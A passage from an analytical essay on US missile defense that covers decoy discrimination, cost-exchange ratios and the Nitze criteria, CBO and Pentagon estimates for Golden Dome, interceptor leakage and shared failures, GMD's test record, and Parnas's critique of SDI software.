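Poor discrimination also makes defense more expensive. In *Dome of Delusion*, Moric (2025) estimated that the United States would have to spend eight times as much as a Russian or Chinese attacker even if its sensors rejected every decoy and its interceptors hit 90 percent of the time. With two unidentified decoys per warhead and a hit rate of 50 percent, the ratio rose to about 70 to 1. The decoys contribute to this increase by tripling the number of targets, and the lower hit rate accounts for most of the rest.

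### Three verdicts on discrimination

Sessler and colleagues concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures that would defeat the planned American system. They argued that the attacker had the advantage of moving second, because the United States would have to choose its radars and interceptors years in advance and an enemy could then design balloons to fool them. US intelligence agencies had similarly judged in 1999 that countries such as North Korea could develop simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

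The public summary of JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010) supports part of this. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, had access to classified information for the study. The group agreed that an attacker with enough time, money and expertise could in principle field countermeasures that the defense couldn't handle at a reasonable extra cost. But it also found that "much remains to be learned about the practical feasibility and effectiveness" of such devices.

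The National Academies committee was more hopeful, although it called discrimination the most formidable challenge for midcourse defense and said no practical system could avoid it. It judged that the United States could achieve adequate discrimination in the near term and had a reasonable chance of staying generally ahead of North Korea and Iran. It proposed watching the objects for a long time with X-band radars and combining the results with data from the interceptors' infrared sensors.

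That judgment applied to a redesigned system, planned in 2012, that the Pentagon didn't build. In 2025, the American Physical Society group found that the existing system, GMD, still lacked continuous X-band coverage. The new radar at Clear, Alaska, uses longer wavelengths, which show less detail, and current kill vehicles can receive only limited information from other sensors after they separate from their boosters. The group concluded that the Missile Defense Agency had made little progress on telling warheads from decoys. Its report doesn't show that the 2012 plan would have failed.

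### The trouble with building decoys

Uzi Rubin, who had directed Israel's missile defense organization, checked some of the main calculations in the 2000 study and found them correct. He objected that the countermeasures were easy to imagine but hard to build, and that the defense would keep improving too. He also asked why American and British forces weren't already using antisimulation if it was such a good idea.

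Dietz, Fetter and six colleagues, who had all helped write the study, answered him in *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"* (2000). They explained that those forces had prepared for a different defense. The system around Moscow had a low-frequency radar that simpler decoys could fool. Its interceptors were nuclear-armed, so they could destroy several balloons at once, and some worked inside the atmosphere.

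That answer is reasonable for the United States but less convincing for Britain. The original study had described Chevaline, a British system for Polaris submarine missiles that reportedly enclosed its warheads in balloons and released them among many empty ones. Chevaline is the closest known example of antisimulation in service, and it was a troubled program. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses it as evidence that robust countermeasures can be expensive and slow to develop. However, Chevaline also had to get past interceptors inside the atmosphere, so it included heavy decoys, reportedly with small thrusters to compensate for air drag. An attacker facing only GMD could leave out the heavy decoys.

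The United States also struggled to develop countermeasures. By 1978 its main program had spent more than $1.9 billion (about $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars), although some of this went to maneuvering warheads. Chaff took almost a decade to develop, and an early dispenser for the Minuteman missile didn't fully hide the warhead. The first countermeasures for Polaris took nearly three years to deliver and would not have worked against the Soviet Galosh defense, because the jammers and chaff were designed for the wrong frequencies and the decoys were too small for Galosh's radars to detect.

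In 1961 the Soviet Union tested three countermeasures against its own experimental missile defense. According to Grigory Kisunko, who designed the defense, operators picked out the inflatable decoys and intercepted the missile, a device meant to reduce the warhead's radar reflection failed to open, and a change in the radar's pulses defeated the jammer. The institute that built the countermeasures says a state commission rated all three highly after further tests that ended in 1963. Both sources had an interest in making their own work look good, but the Soviet Union did keep developing countermeasures for decades.

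CSIS argues that the main difficulty with a countermeasure is proving that it works. An attacker can test its decoy balloons against its own radars, but not against the actual American system. It may not know which measurements the defense relies on, and a software update could make its decoys useless without the attacker knowing. Flight tests help the attacker find mistakes, but American sensors may collect data from them for the next update. The US Air Force was so unsure of its own countermeasures that in 1969 it judged an attack with only real warheads to be the least risky way through an advanced defense.

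### How much of this applies to North Korea

The Polaris engineers' mistake would be easier to avoid today. Published reports give the frequency bands of the main American radars, and a metal-coated balloon hides its contents from all of those radars. Dietz and colleagues argued that an attacker could test such balloons adequately on the ground, and the American Physical Society group also thinks this might be possible. Decoys that imitate a warhead might still need flight tests.

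North Korea may also be willing to accept more doubt about its decoys than the US Air Force was, because its threat could be effective if it had a fair chance of getting one warhead through. It loses little by trying decoys that fail, while the defender may lose a city if it can't tell decoys from warheads. But a country with few missiles and few tests may not discover that its balloons don't inflate properly. US intelligence agencies think North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, but it hasn't demonstrated them on a long-range missile.

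Sankaran and Fetter argue that there is no lasting technical solution to countermeasures, and that North Korea might have access to mature Russian or Chinese designs. Their evidence for that access is the 1999 intelligence estimate that Russia and China might sell such technology. The estimate makes a sale plausible but doesn't show that one took place.

Their broader argument depends on countermeasures being easier to improve than the defense. Herbert York made a similar point in 1969 about people who thought that a country able to reach the Moon could surely build a missile defense. He wrote that the comparison would be fairer if someone were to "jerk the moon away just before the astronauts landed." A software update can be faster to produce than a new decoy, as CSIS says, but software can only use differences that the sensors record, and new sensors take years to build. JASON found that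 the Missile Defense Agency was slow to adapt, partly because it had already invested in expensive hardware.

The 2000 study probably overstated how easily any country with long-range missiles could defeat the defense. A first generation of decoys could well fail, as several American and Soviet ones did, and the Pentagon's test office says GMD has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But the critics' central claim has held up better. Nobody has publicly shown that GMD can reliably find a warhead hidden among good decoys, and a modest number of such decoys is enough to exhaust its interceptors.

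CSIS also points out that American-built defenses in Ukraine have shot down Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. Patriot, the best known of these defenses, intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind, so its success is weak evidence that midcourse defense works.

### What machine learning could add

Machine learning could help distinguish warheads from decoys using the existing sensors. A program could learn from labeled examples how brightness, reflection and wobble change together over several minutes, rather than relying on an engineer to specify what a warhead looks like. If this increased the gap between the average scores of warheads and balloons in the table from two standard deviations to three, a defense that rejected 90 percent of the balloons would ignore the warhead about 4 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. Its chance of destroying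 the warhead with the same 12 interceptors would rise from 73 to 92 percent.

A program that learns to tell warheads from decoys needs realistic examples, which are hard to get. GMD has had few intercept tests, and any decoys in them were much easier to identify than a capable enemy's would be. Simulations can produce as many examples as a programmer wants, but the American Physical Society group reports that the Missile Defense Agency developed its own models of enemy threats and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. A program trained on those models would learn to recognize the Missile Defense Agency's version of a North Korean decoy. Real decoys might look quite different, and the defense might first encounter them during an attack.

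A learning program could get better examples from tests that JASON proposed in 2010 for other reasons. JASON recommended that an independent agency design countermeasures, simulate their performance and, where justified, fly them in intercept tests. Those tests would give the program decoys built by people trying to fool it. They still couldn't help it tell whether a balloon held a warhead if the balloon looked the same to every sensor either way.

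## What an intercept costs compared with an attack

Better discrimination saves interceptors. How much that helps the defender depends on what interceptors cost compared with the missiles they have to stop. The cost-exchange ratio measures this. It is what the defender must spend to cancel one more unit of attack, divided by what that unit costs the attacker:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors needed per added missile × cost of one interceptor) ÷ cost of the added missile

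If the ratio is above 1, the attacker can cancel each improvement in the defense for less than the defender paid for it.

Suppose an interceptor costs $100 million, and so does an ICBM with one warhead. A defender who fires four interceptors at the warhead spends four times the cost of the missile. If the missile also releases 20 balloons that the sensors can't tell from the warhead, the defender has to fire at all 21 objects and spends 84 times the cost of the missile. A sensor that rejects three quarters of the balloons lowers that to 24 times.

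The ratio applies "at the margin," meaning it counts only what each side would have to spend next. It leaves out radars and research the defender has already paid for, because an attacker deciding whether to build another missile cares about what the defender would have to add in response. A defense can therefore be very expensive overall and still have a good ratio if most of the money went into equipment that can handle extra missiles.

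### The Nitze criteria

The Reagan administration made a good ratio of defense costs to attack costs a condition for its own program. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan and the secretary of state on arms control, laid out a long-term plan in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes his summary, in which the United States would seek deep cuts in offensive nuclear weapons over ten years, then a transition to relying more on non-nuclear defenses to deter war. Eventually both sides might give up nuclear weapons altogether.

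That transition would go badly if defenses cost more than the missiles they stopped, because each side could respond to the other's defenses by building more missiles. Soviet officials were already saying that SDI would force them to do this. Nitze set three conditions, now called the Nitze criteria. A defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin," meaning that extending it would cost less than overcoming the extension. According to the encyclopedia article *Nitze criteria*, Nike Zeus would have had trouble with the survival test because it was highly vulnerable to the ICBMs it was supposed to stop.

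Reagan made the criteria official policy that May in a secret directive, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). He argued that the cost criterion would create "a powerful incentive" for the Soviet Union not to respond with more offensive weapons. The directive covered how officials should explain SDI to the public and to other governments, and the criteria proved useful for that. An internal memo published by the State Department credits them with shielding SDI from the charge that it was destabilizing, and warns that dropping them "could reopen fundamental questions about the wisdom of the program itself."

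According to the same memo, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had never been enthusiastic about the criteria, especially cost-effectiveness. Some of his subordinates suspected that Nitze wanted to trade SDI away for an arms agreement, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* record a request that Reagan approve deployment in phases and begin the first as soon as possible. That would have committed the country to the first phase before anyone could know whether extending the finished system would cost less than overcoming it.

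Congress adopted its own deployment criteria, which the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988) lists among the legislation shaping the program. Nitze kept urging survivability and marginal cost-effectiveness after George H. W. Bush took office, according to *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a later chapter of the biography. SDI was never deployed, so no president had to decide whether it met the criteria.

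### The price of stopping ten missiles

Golden Dome has revived the question of cost, with much larger sums involved. The Pentagon has published too little about its design for outsiders to price it, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes budgets for Congress, priced a hypothetical system that could do roughly what Trump's executive order calls for. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), published on May 12, gives a total of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years in 2026 dollars, including just over $1 trillion to buy the equipment.

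Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes a system with four layers of interceptors: 7,800 interceptor satellites, three sites with 60 long-range ground-based interceptors each, four sites with 48 smaller interceptors each, and 35 regional sites with THAAD, Patriot and similar weapons. The CBO expects the system to handle a North Korean attack or a small Russian or Chinese one, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

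The satellites cost more than everything else combined. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the CBO's reasoning at length. Each satellite costs about $22 million and lasts five years, so the Pentagon would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year and buy roughly 30,000 over two decades. Buying them would cost $723 billion and operating them another $20 billion, or $743 billion in all. For that money, the satellites could engage ten ICBMs launched at almost the same time:

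$743 billion ÷ 10 missiles = about $74 billion per missile

This is an average, but the cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of defending against one more missile with the attacker's cost of adding it. At the same rate, defending against an eleventh missile would require about 780 more satellites in orbit and buying 3,000 over 20 years. At $22 million each, they would cost $66 billion. If the missile costs the attacker $100 million, the ratio is 660. Even if it costs $1 billion, the ratio is 66.

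Cheaper launches wouldn't lower the CBO's cost estimate for the space layer much. The CBO already assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, about an eighth of what SpaceX charges today, and at that price launches make up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost.

Without the satellites, the CBO's system would cost $448 billion, but it would no longer do what the executive order requires. Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) quotes the CBO as saying that space-based interceptors "have a high cost per kill."

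### The Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon's figure of $185 billion covers ten years. General Guetlein rejected the CBO's estimate within days. "They're not estimating what we're building," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026). He argued that the office had taken early-2000s technology designed to protect small areas overseas and multiplied it to cover the whole country. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*, he also said that the CBO's price for a space-based interceptor did not meet the program's affordability targets and that he expected industry to find a cheaper design.

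Guetlein is right that the CBO priced a different system, and the CBO doesn't claim otherwise. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost and that "to their credit, they say so." But the Pentagon is partly responsible for the uncertainty. In August, the CBO's director for national security analysis said the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association.

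The two estimates are closer than they look if the Pentagon buys few or no interceptor satellites. The Pentagon's figure works out to about $18.5 billion a year, and the CBO's system would cost about $22 billion a year without the space layer. In Defense One's article, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute concludes that the gap can only mean the administration isn't building what the executive order described, and that $185 billion buys an incremental improvement on existing defenses.

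The objection is a weaker defense of the satellites themselves, because better technology could make each one much cheaper but would do less to reduce the number required. Even at Stein and colleagues' very low price of $1.3 million per interceptor, countering one more missile would cost about $3.9 billion. To bring that down to the cost of a $100 million missile, each satellite would have to cost about $33,000, including launch. At the CBO's optimistic price, launching a 700 kg satellite alone costs $350,000.

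Guetlein grants that nobody has shown these weapons to be affordable in large numbers, which he calls "an economics and scalability problem" rather than a physics problem. He would produce them only if the Pentagon can afford them. This condition is weaker than Nitze's, because a constellation could fit the Pentagon's budget and still cost far more to enlarge than an enemy would spend to defeat it.

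### What the target is worth

Supporters of missile defense have long argued that critics rely too much on the cost-exchange ratio. During the SDI debate, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that the ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the program, because technology changes and because Soviet countermeasures would cost more than critics claimed. The ratio is a forecast, and the troubled history of decoys shows that such forecasts can overstate the attacker's advantage. Some supporters go further and argue that a defense can be worth buying even when the ratio favors the attacker.

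One reason is that interceptors protect things worth far more than the attacking missile. Once a missile is in flight, its price no longer matters to the defender. Firing makes sense if:

cost of the interceptors < reduction in the chance of losing the target × value of the target

In the earlier example, four interceptors cost $400 million and cut the chance of losing a city from certainty to about 4 percent. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so a warhead that killed a million people would do at least $10 trillion of damage. The interceptors would still be worth firing if they cost 20,000 times as much.

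The same reasoning can justify buying a defense in advance. Paying $74 billion to be able to engage one missile would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing a city over 20 years by three quarters of a percentage point. But this assumes that the attacker doesn't respond. If North Korea can add a missile for $100 million, the United States has to spend another $66 billion to get back to where it was. And even if protecting a city is worth that much, the same money might reduce the danger more if the government spent it on something other than interceptors.

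The argument therefore works best when nobody is trying to beat the defense. Lamb and Grego (2026) say in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that a missile launched by accident could carry five to ten warheads. The warheads would be very hard to stop once they had separated, but nobody would have chosen the size of the launch to exceed the number of interceptors available.

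### When the defender is richer

A rich defender may also be able to outspend a poor attacker despite a bad ratio. If both devote the same share of their economies to the contest, the defender can keep up as long as:

cost-exchange ratio < defender's economy ÷ attacker's economy

The American economy is roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, so by this measure the United States could tolerate a ratio of 660. Its economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, so it could tolerate the ratio of 8 that Moric calculated for a defense with near-perfect sensors and interceptors, but not the ratio of 70 that followed from less optimistic assumptions. Against China, whose economy is well over half as large as the American one, the United States would fall behind at any ratio above 2.

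The size of an economy shows only what a country could spend. Countering ten more North Korean missiles with interceptors in orbit would cost about $660 billion, or $33 billion a year. For 2027 the administration asked for a little over $17 billion for Golden Dome through a special budget bill, and in November a Republican-led committee slashed the request in its draft (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Guetlein seems to accept that there is a limit, saying, "We cannot protect this nation and bankrupt it at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Guetlein On Golden Dome*). North Korea might also care much more about being able to reach the United States than American voters care about preventing it, and so spend a larger share of its economy.

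### Defending only some targets

The defender can improve the cost ratio by protecting only some of its targets and keeping secret which ones. Specialists call this selective or preferential defense.

Suppose the United States has 100 missile silos and needs 20 to survive so it can retaliate. One warhead destroys an undefended silo. The United States also has 60 interceptors, each of which can protect any silo and, for simplicity, always hits. It waits to see where the warheads are going, picks a few silos at random, stops every warhead heading for those and lets the rest through. The table compares this strategy with firing at warheads regardless of their targets.

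| Warheads aimed at each silo | Total warheads | Silos surviving with selective defense | Silos surviving if the defender fires at random warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 300 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 15 | 0 |

An attacker that goes from two warheads per silo to three uses 100 more warheads but destroys only ten more silos. It has to spread the extra warheads over all 100 silos because it doesn't know which ones the defender will protect. If it knew which 30 would survive, it could destroy them all with 30 extra warheads.

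In general, the number of interceptors needed for each added warhead is:

share of targets that must survive × interceptors needed to stop one warhead

If the defender fires one interceptor at each warhead, it needs 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 new interceptors for each new warhead, so one new interceptor offsets five new warheads. If it has to fire four at each warhead, it needs 0.8, and it still spends less than the attacker as long as an interceptor costs no more than a warhead and its share of the missile.

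Selective defense works when the targets are interchangeable and the defender can tolerate losing most of them. It also requires sensors that survive the attack and show where each warhead is heading in time to intercept it. Missile silos meet these conditions fairly well, which helps explain why Safeguard's goal was more achievable than its predecessors'. Golden Dome might use the same method to protect national leaders, one of its first priorities, if they could be in any of several shelters, but the method would not help protect a well-known building.

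### Why cities are the hardest case

A government can't give up 80 cities to save the other 20. If every city has to survive, the share in the formula rises from 0.2 to 1, and the defender loses the advantage of choosing which cities to protect.

Terminal defense of cities favors the attacker, because the defender has to station interceptors at every city while the attacker can send its next missile to any of them. If there are 50 cities and each warhead takes four interceptors, one added single-warhead missile forces the defender to buy 200 more interceptors, whereas the equivalent number for the silos was less than one.

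Midcourse interceptors avoid this problem because a few sites can cover the whole country, but 20 convincing decoy balloons raise the number back to 84. Interceptors in orbit avoid both problems, but the defender has to maintain 780 more satellites for each missile added to the launch.

A city's great value strengthens the case for defending it but also makes small failures intolerable. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that a limited Russian or Chinese strike, intended to coerce the United States, might consist of a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. If the CBO's satellites destroyed ten of those missiles, which is all they could engage at once, the other two would release about ten warheads. The ground-based layers would then have to stop all of them to save every city.

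## Why extra layers and tests gave limited assurance

A defender who can't afford to let any warhead through can fire several interceptors at each one. It can also build layers, with different weapons attacking at different points in the flight. Both approaches rely on the same arithmetic. If each shot has a probability p of hitting, and one miss doesn't make the next more likely, the share of warheads that gets past n shots is:

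leakage = (1 − p)^n

Each GMD interceptor has about a 55 percent chance of destroying a warhead, so a warhead targeted by four interceptors has about a 4 percent chance of getting through. The chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack is then (1 − 0.041)^10, or about 66 percent. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would use 40 of the 44 interceptors, even if the attacker used no decoys.

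Leakage of 4 percent, or about one warhead in 25, would be excellent against conventional warheads, because each one that got through might wreck a building or a runway. Against ten nuclear warheads, the same defense leaves a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city. James Wells, who co-chaired the American Physical Society group, said Americans should be able to "feel assured that millions of people will not die" (Thomas 2022, *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable*). If that assurance means a 99 percent chance of stopping all ten, leakage can't be more than about 0.1 percent. Achieving that at GMD's hit rate would take nine shots at each warhead, or 90 interceptors.

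### When interceptors fail together

Firing more interceptors helps only if the misses have separate causes. The American Physical Society group points out that extra interceptors won't improve the result if they share a design flaw or if none of them can pick out the warhead. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw makes several supposedly separate defenses fail together.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some shared flaw makes every interceptor miss. The chance of stopping one warhead is then:

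0.9 × (1 − 0.45^n)

As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the result approaches but never exceeds 90 percent. The same limit applies to an attack by ten warheads.

| Shots at each warhead | Interceptors needed | Chance of stopping all ten if misses are independent | Chance with a 10% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 40 | 66% | 59% |
| 6 | 60 | 92% | 83% |
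| 8 | 80 | 98% | 88% |
| 12 | 120 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

A defender with 80 interceptors would gain less than two percentage points by buying 40 more, but about ten by finding and removing the shared flaw.

The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the real figure can't be measured by tests that fire one interceptor at a time. In one hypothetical system, each interceptor has an independent 55 percent chance of hitting. In another, all the interceptors hit in 55 percent of attacks and all miss in the rest, perhaps because the enemy's decoys fool the sensors in some attacks but not others. Single-shot tests would produce the same record for both systems, but with four shots at a warhead, the first would stop it 96 percent of the time and the second only 55 percent.

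GMD interceptors have shared at least one serious flaw. In a December 2010 test, an interceptor missed because vibration from its thrusters disrupted the kill vehicle's guidance unit. The Missile Defense Agency already had interceptors of the same design in silos, and it didn't hit a target with a corrected version until June 2014. Firing four of the uncorrected interceptors at a warhead would have given much less protection than the formula implies.

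A second type of weapon helps more than another copy of the first, because it is less likely to have the same defect. In 2020 the Missile Defense Agency proposed backing up GMD with the Navy's Aegis interceptors and an upgraded THAAD. If three layers each stopped 80 percent of warheads and failed independently, only 0.8 percent (0.2^3) would get through. But Aegis, like GMD, would attack ICBM warheads in space, where decoys that fooled GMD could also fool Aegis. Aegis would also need tracking data from distant radars to cover much of the country, and the existing system depends on a small number of large radars. THAAD is the most independent of the three because it can also intercept warheads inside the atmosphere, but light decoys could still mislead it until the last minute of a warhead's flight.

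The layers also share a command network, so an intruder who corrupted the tracking data could mislead several layers at once. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) warns in its fiscal year 2025 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that the whole system has "an extensive cyber-attack surface" that nobody has rigorously tested under realistic conditions.

The defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing again only after a miss. Specialists call this shoot-look-shoot. With a 55 percent hit rate and a limit of four shots, the defender would use an average of about 1.7 interceptors per warhead instead of four, and the same share of warheads would get through. This method depends on an accurate check, since a false report of a hit would end the firing too early. The agency has never tested GMD this way. Its experimental satellite sensors detect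 the flash of a collision, but their designers didn't build them to tell whether the interceptor had struck a warhead or a decoy. Machi's *MDA Cancels Space-based Kill Assessment in '26 Budget Request* reports that the agency has asked to cancel the experiment to free money for other priorities, including Golden Dome.

### Twenty tests

GMD's 11 hits in 20 intercept tests since 1999 give only a rough estimate of its reliability. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true hit rate is about 32 to 77 percent. Across that range, the chance that four shots per warhead would stop all ten warheads runs from under 10 percent to about 97 percent.

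Even that range applies only to attacks that resemble the tests. Only two of the scripted tests used a target with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the agency chose a time when sunlight would make the target look bright against a dark background. When it included decoys, it made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference.

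The Missile Defense Agency has never tested the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system against several missiles at once. In its March 2019 "salvo" test, the agency fired two interceptors at one missile, the second about 50 seconds after the first (Wasserbly, *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*).

The agency thinks its critics are too harsh. Its spokesman, Robert Carver, replied to the physicists' study in Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats*. He said that since 2017 GMD had faced two ICBM targets in "operationally realistic scenarios," and that the interceptors had found and destroyed both warheads despite countermeasures on both targets. Agency officials have also long argued that outside critics lack classified data and that safety rules limit how realistic a test can be. Frederick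 Lamb, who chaired the study, answered that his group had drawn on the 2012 National Academies report, whose authors had seen classified material.

Carver's reply is good evidence that the newer interceptors can hit an ICBM-range target. The early failures involved older equipment, so the 55 percent average may understate what the best interceptors can do. But even at a 55 percent hit rate, GMD would have about a one-in-four chance of passing three tests in a row, one of them with two interceptors.

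The Missile Defense Agency has also cited 92 successes in 112 attempts (82 percent) across all its programs from 2001 to 2021. Most of those attempts involved THAAD, Aegis and Patriot, which were built for shorter-range missiles, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how well GMD works.

GMD's latest publicly reported intercept was in December 2023, when an interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile dropped from a cargo plane, as Janes reported. The interceptor used only two of its three booster stages, which lets it engage closer targets. In June 2025 the new radar in Alaska tracked an ICBM-like target and passed the data to GMD, which simulated the intercept. The agency's director has told Congress that he plans test events at least every quarter, but these will cover the whole missile defense program, not just GMD (Collins 2026). DOT&E had rejected an earlier version of the agency's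 test plan in December 2024 because it lacked the resources for future flight tests.

More tests would help, but they couldn't prove that the system was nearly perfect. To show with 95 percent confidence that leakage is below 0.1 percent, the agency would need about 3,000 successful engagements in a row. At $200 million to $300 million per test, that would cost $600 billion to $900 billion.

Engineers therefore use flight tests to check computer simulations and run those simulations thousands of times. This works if the simulations are accurate. But in fiscal year 2024 the agency stopped funding its main digital simulation of the complete system, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without a simulation of the whole system.

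The agency has a reason to prefer easy tests. It says testing helps discourage other countries from acquiring missiles by showing that the United States can defeat them. A public failure would undercut that message. DOT&E has reported since 2022 that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to imitate combat.

### Parnas and the software that nobody could try out

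The computer scientist David Parnas had raised a more basic objection to such testing during SDI. Parnas was an authority on organizing large programs and had worked on software for military aircraft. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the SDI office on computing and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

He started from the difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge that holds 10 tons and 20 tons will almost certainly hold 15, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer the rest. A program that handles 10 objects and 20 objects correctly may still crash at 15 if that number triggers a faulty instruction. A large program has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

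Programmers deal with errors in software by releasing it, watching it fail and correcting it. Parnas argued that SDI's programmers couldn't do this, because the software's first real use would be in a nuclear war lasting an hour or so, with no time to find a bug. They would also have to write it without knowing what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, since the Soviet Union could change them. He thought mathematical proof wouldn't solve this, because proving that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification correctly describes the enemy.

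Parnas argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the software, and that the United States therefore could not safely give up its nuclear missiles in exchange for it. He didn't claim that the software would certainly fail.

The panel he had left, by then known as the Eastport Study Group, accepted part of his criticism in its December 1985 reply. It agreed that contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated software as something to add later, and that their tightly centralized plans might have needed programs too complex to build. The panel recommended a design that would keep the software simple. Small groups of satellites would fight mostly on their own and exchange only limited information, so the failure of one group wouldn't stop the others. Engineers could also test one group thoroughly and infer from the results how the whole system would behave.

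Such a system wastes shots. If ten satellites each picked one of ten missiles at random, no satellite would target about a third of the missiles. The panel thought some coordination and extra weapons could make up for this, and that the gain in reliability justified them.

In *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987), Parnas replied that the satellites couldn't be as independent as proposed. They would need each other's data to track targets and recognize decoys, and the software for even one satellite would be large. They could also interfere with each other without exchanging messages, so tests of one satellite wouldn't reveal how hundreds would behave together.

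Solomon Buchsbaum, a Bell Labs executive, offered the telephone network as a counterexample because it was huge, spread across the country, and kept working when parts of it failed. Parnas's supporters answered that engineers had improved it through decades of daily use. On January 15, 1990, an AT&T switch in New York reset itself after a minor fault. Its recovery messages triggered a bug in neighboring switches, which reset and passed the problem on. Because all 114 of AT&T's long-distance switches had the same new software, the problem spread across the network, and about half of the calls failed over nine hours.

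The Eastport design protected well against failures that start in one place, but less well against a flaw shared by every satellite. Brilliant Pebbles later adopted much of the design by giving each interceptor its own sensors. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the dispute in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) and judged that there was a significant probability the system would fail catastrophically in its first wartime use.

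In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an incoming Scud because of a timing error in its software. The error grew the longer the computer ran, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours, far longer than the designers expected. It therefore searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers the day before corrected software arrived.

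The Army could fix Patriot during the war because more missiles kept coming. Regional defenses still improve this way. Collins reports that the Missile Defense Agency has sent 15 rapid software updates to Aegis ships, based on lessons from the Red Sea and the defense of Israel. Nobody has had similar practice against ICBMs, and an attack on American cities might not leave time to apply lessons from its first few minutes.

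Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, says the program wants to use its next, larger tests to learn where the system fails, and that the design is "absolutely based on disaggregation," according to DefenseScoop. That sounds like the Eastport panel's advice. But nine companies are helping to develop a network that will connect old and new weapons from several military services. The Pentagon hasn't published the design, so outsiders can't tell whether the weapons could still work if the network went down or spread bad data.

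### Building first and testing later

GMD's builders had less time for testing than they needed. In 1997, planners wanted an integrated test in 1999 and a working system by 2003, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. In 1998, a panel led by retired general Larry Welch warned that the missile defense effort was in a "rush to failure" because it lacked a realistic plan, and recommended restructuring it.

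President Bush's 2004 deadline and the exemption from "fly before you buy" made the problem worse. Much of the technology existed only as prototypes, and the agency cut short the engineering work that normally turns prototypes into dependable products. Defense officials later acknowledged that the schedule and weak oversight had caused many of the reliability problems.

Once the interceptors were in place, the agency had to maintain and repair a design it hadn't finished. It made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle in 15 years. Supporters of the deadline could still reasonably say that a poor defense was better than none, because the United States already had interceptors in the ground when North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

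The last of these was the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, which the Pentagon cancelled in August 2019. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly warned of technical risks, and that the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) and its contractors "did not adequately address" them, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*.

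Its successor, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles on one booster, which gives the defense more shots per launch but means a booster failure would lose them all. In 2024, Defense Daily reported the GAO's view that the schedule was too optimistic and that starting production before finishing the design added risk. The Missile Defense Agency had promised the interceptor by 2028 and now expects it in 2030, after an 18-month delay over its rocket motors (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Collins says the program is now enforcing "technical rigor," with two flight tests of the complete interceptor planned for 2029. Waiting for those tests is an improvement on 2004, when the agency fielded interceptors without doing so.

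Oversight of Golden Dome may be weaker. At an April 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, a senator noted that General Guetlein had received "extraordinary authorities" to run it. Employees at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, worry that staff cuts there will lead to more weapons reaching troops with unresolved problems, according to Legis1's (2026) summary of a GAO report.

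### What better management could fix

Patient engineering can greatly improve a missile defense system, as THAAD shows. THAAD missed its target in its first six intercept attempts, between 1995 and 1999, and the Welch panel's warning also applied to it. The Army and its contractor then spent years redesigning the missile before they resumed testing, and its later test record was excellent.

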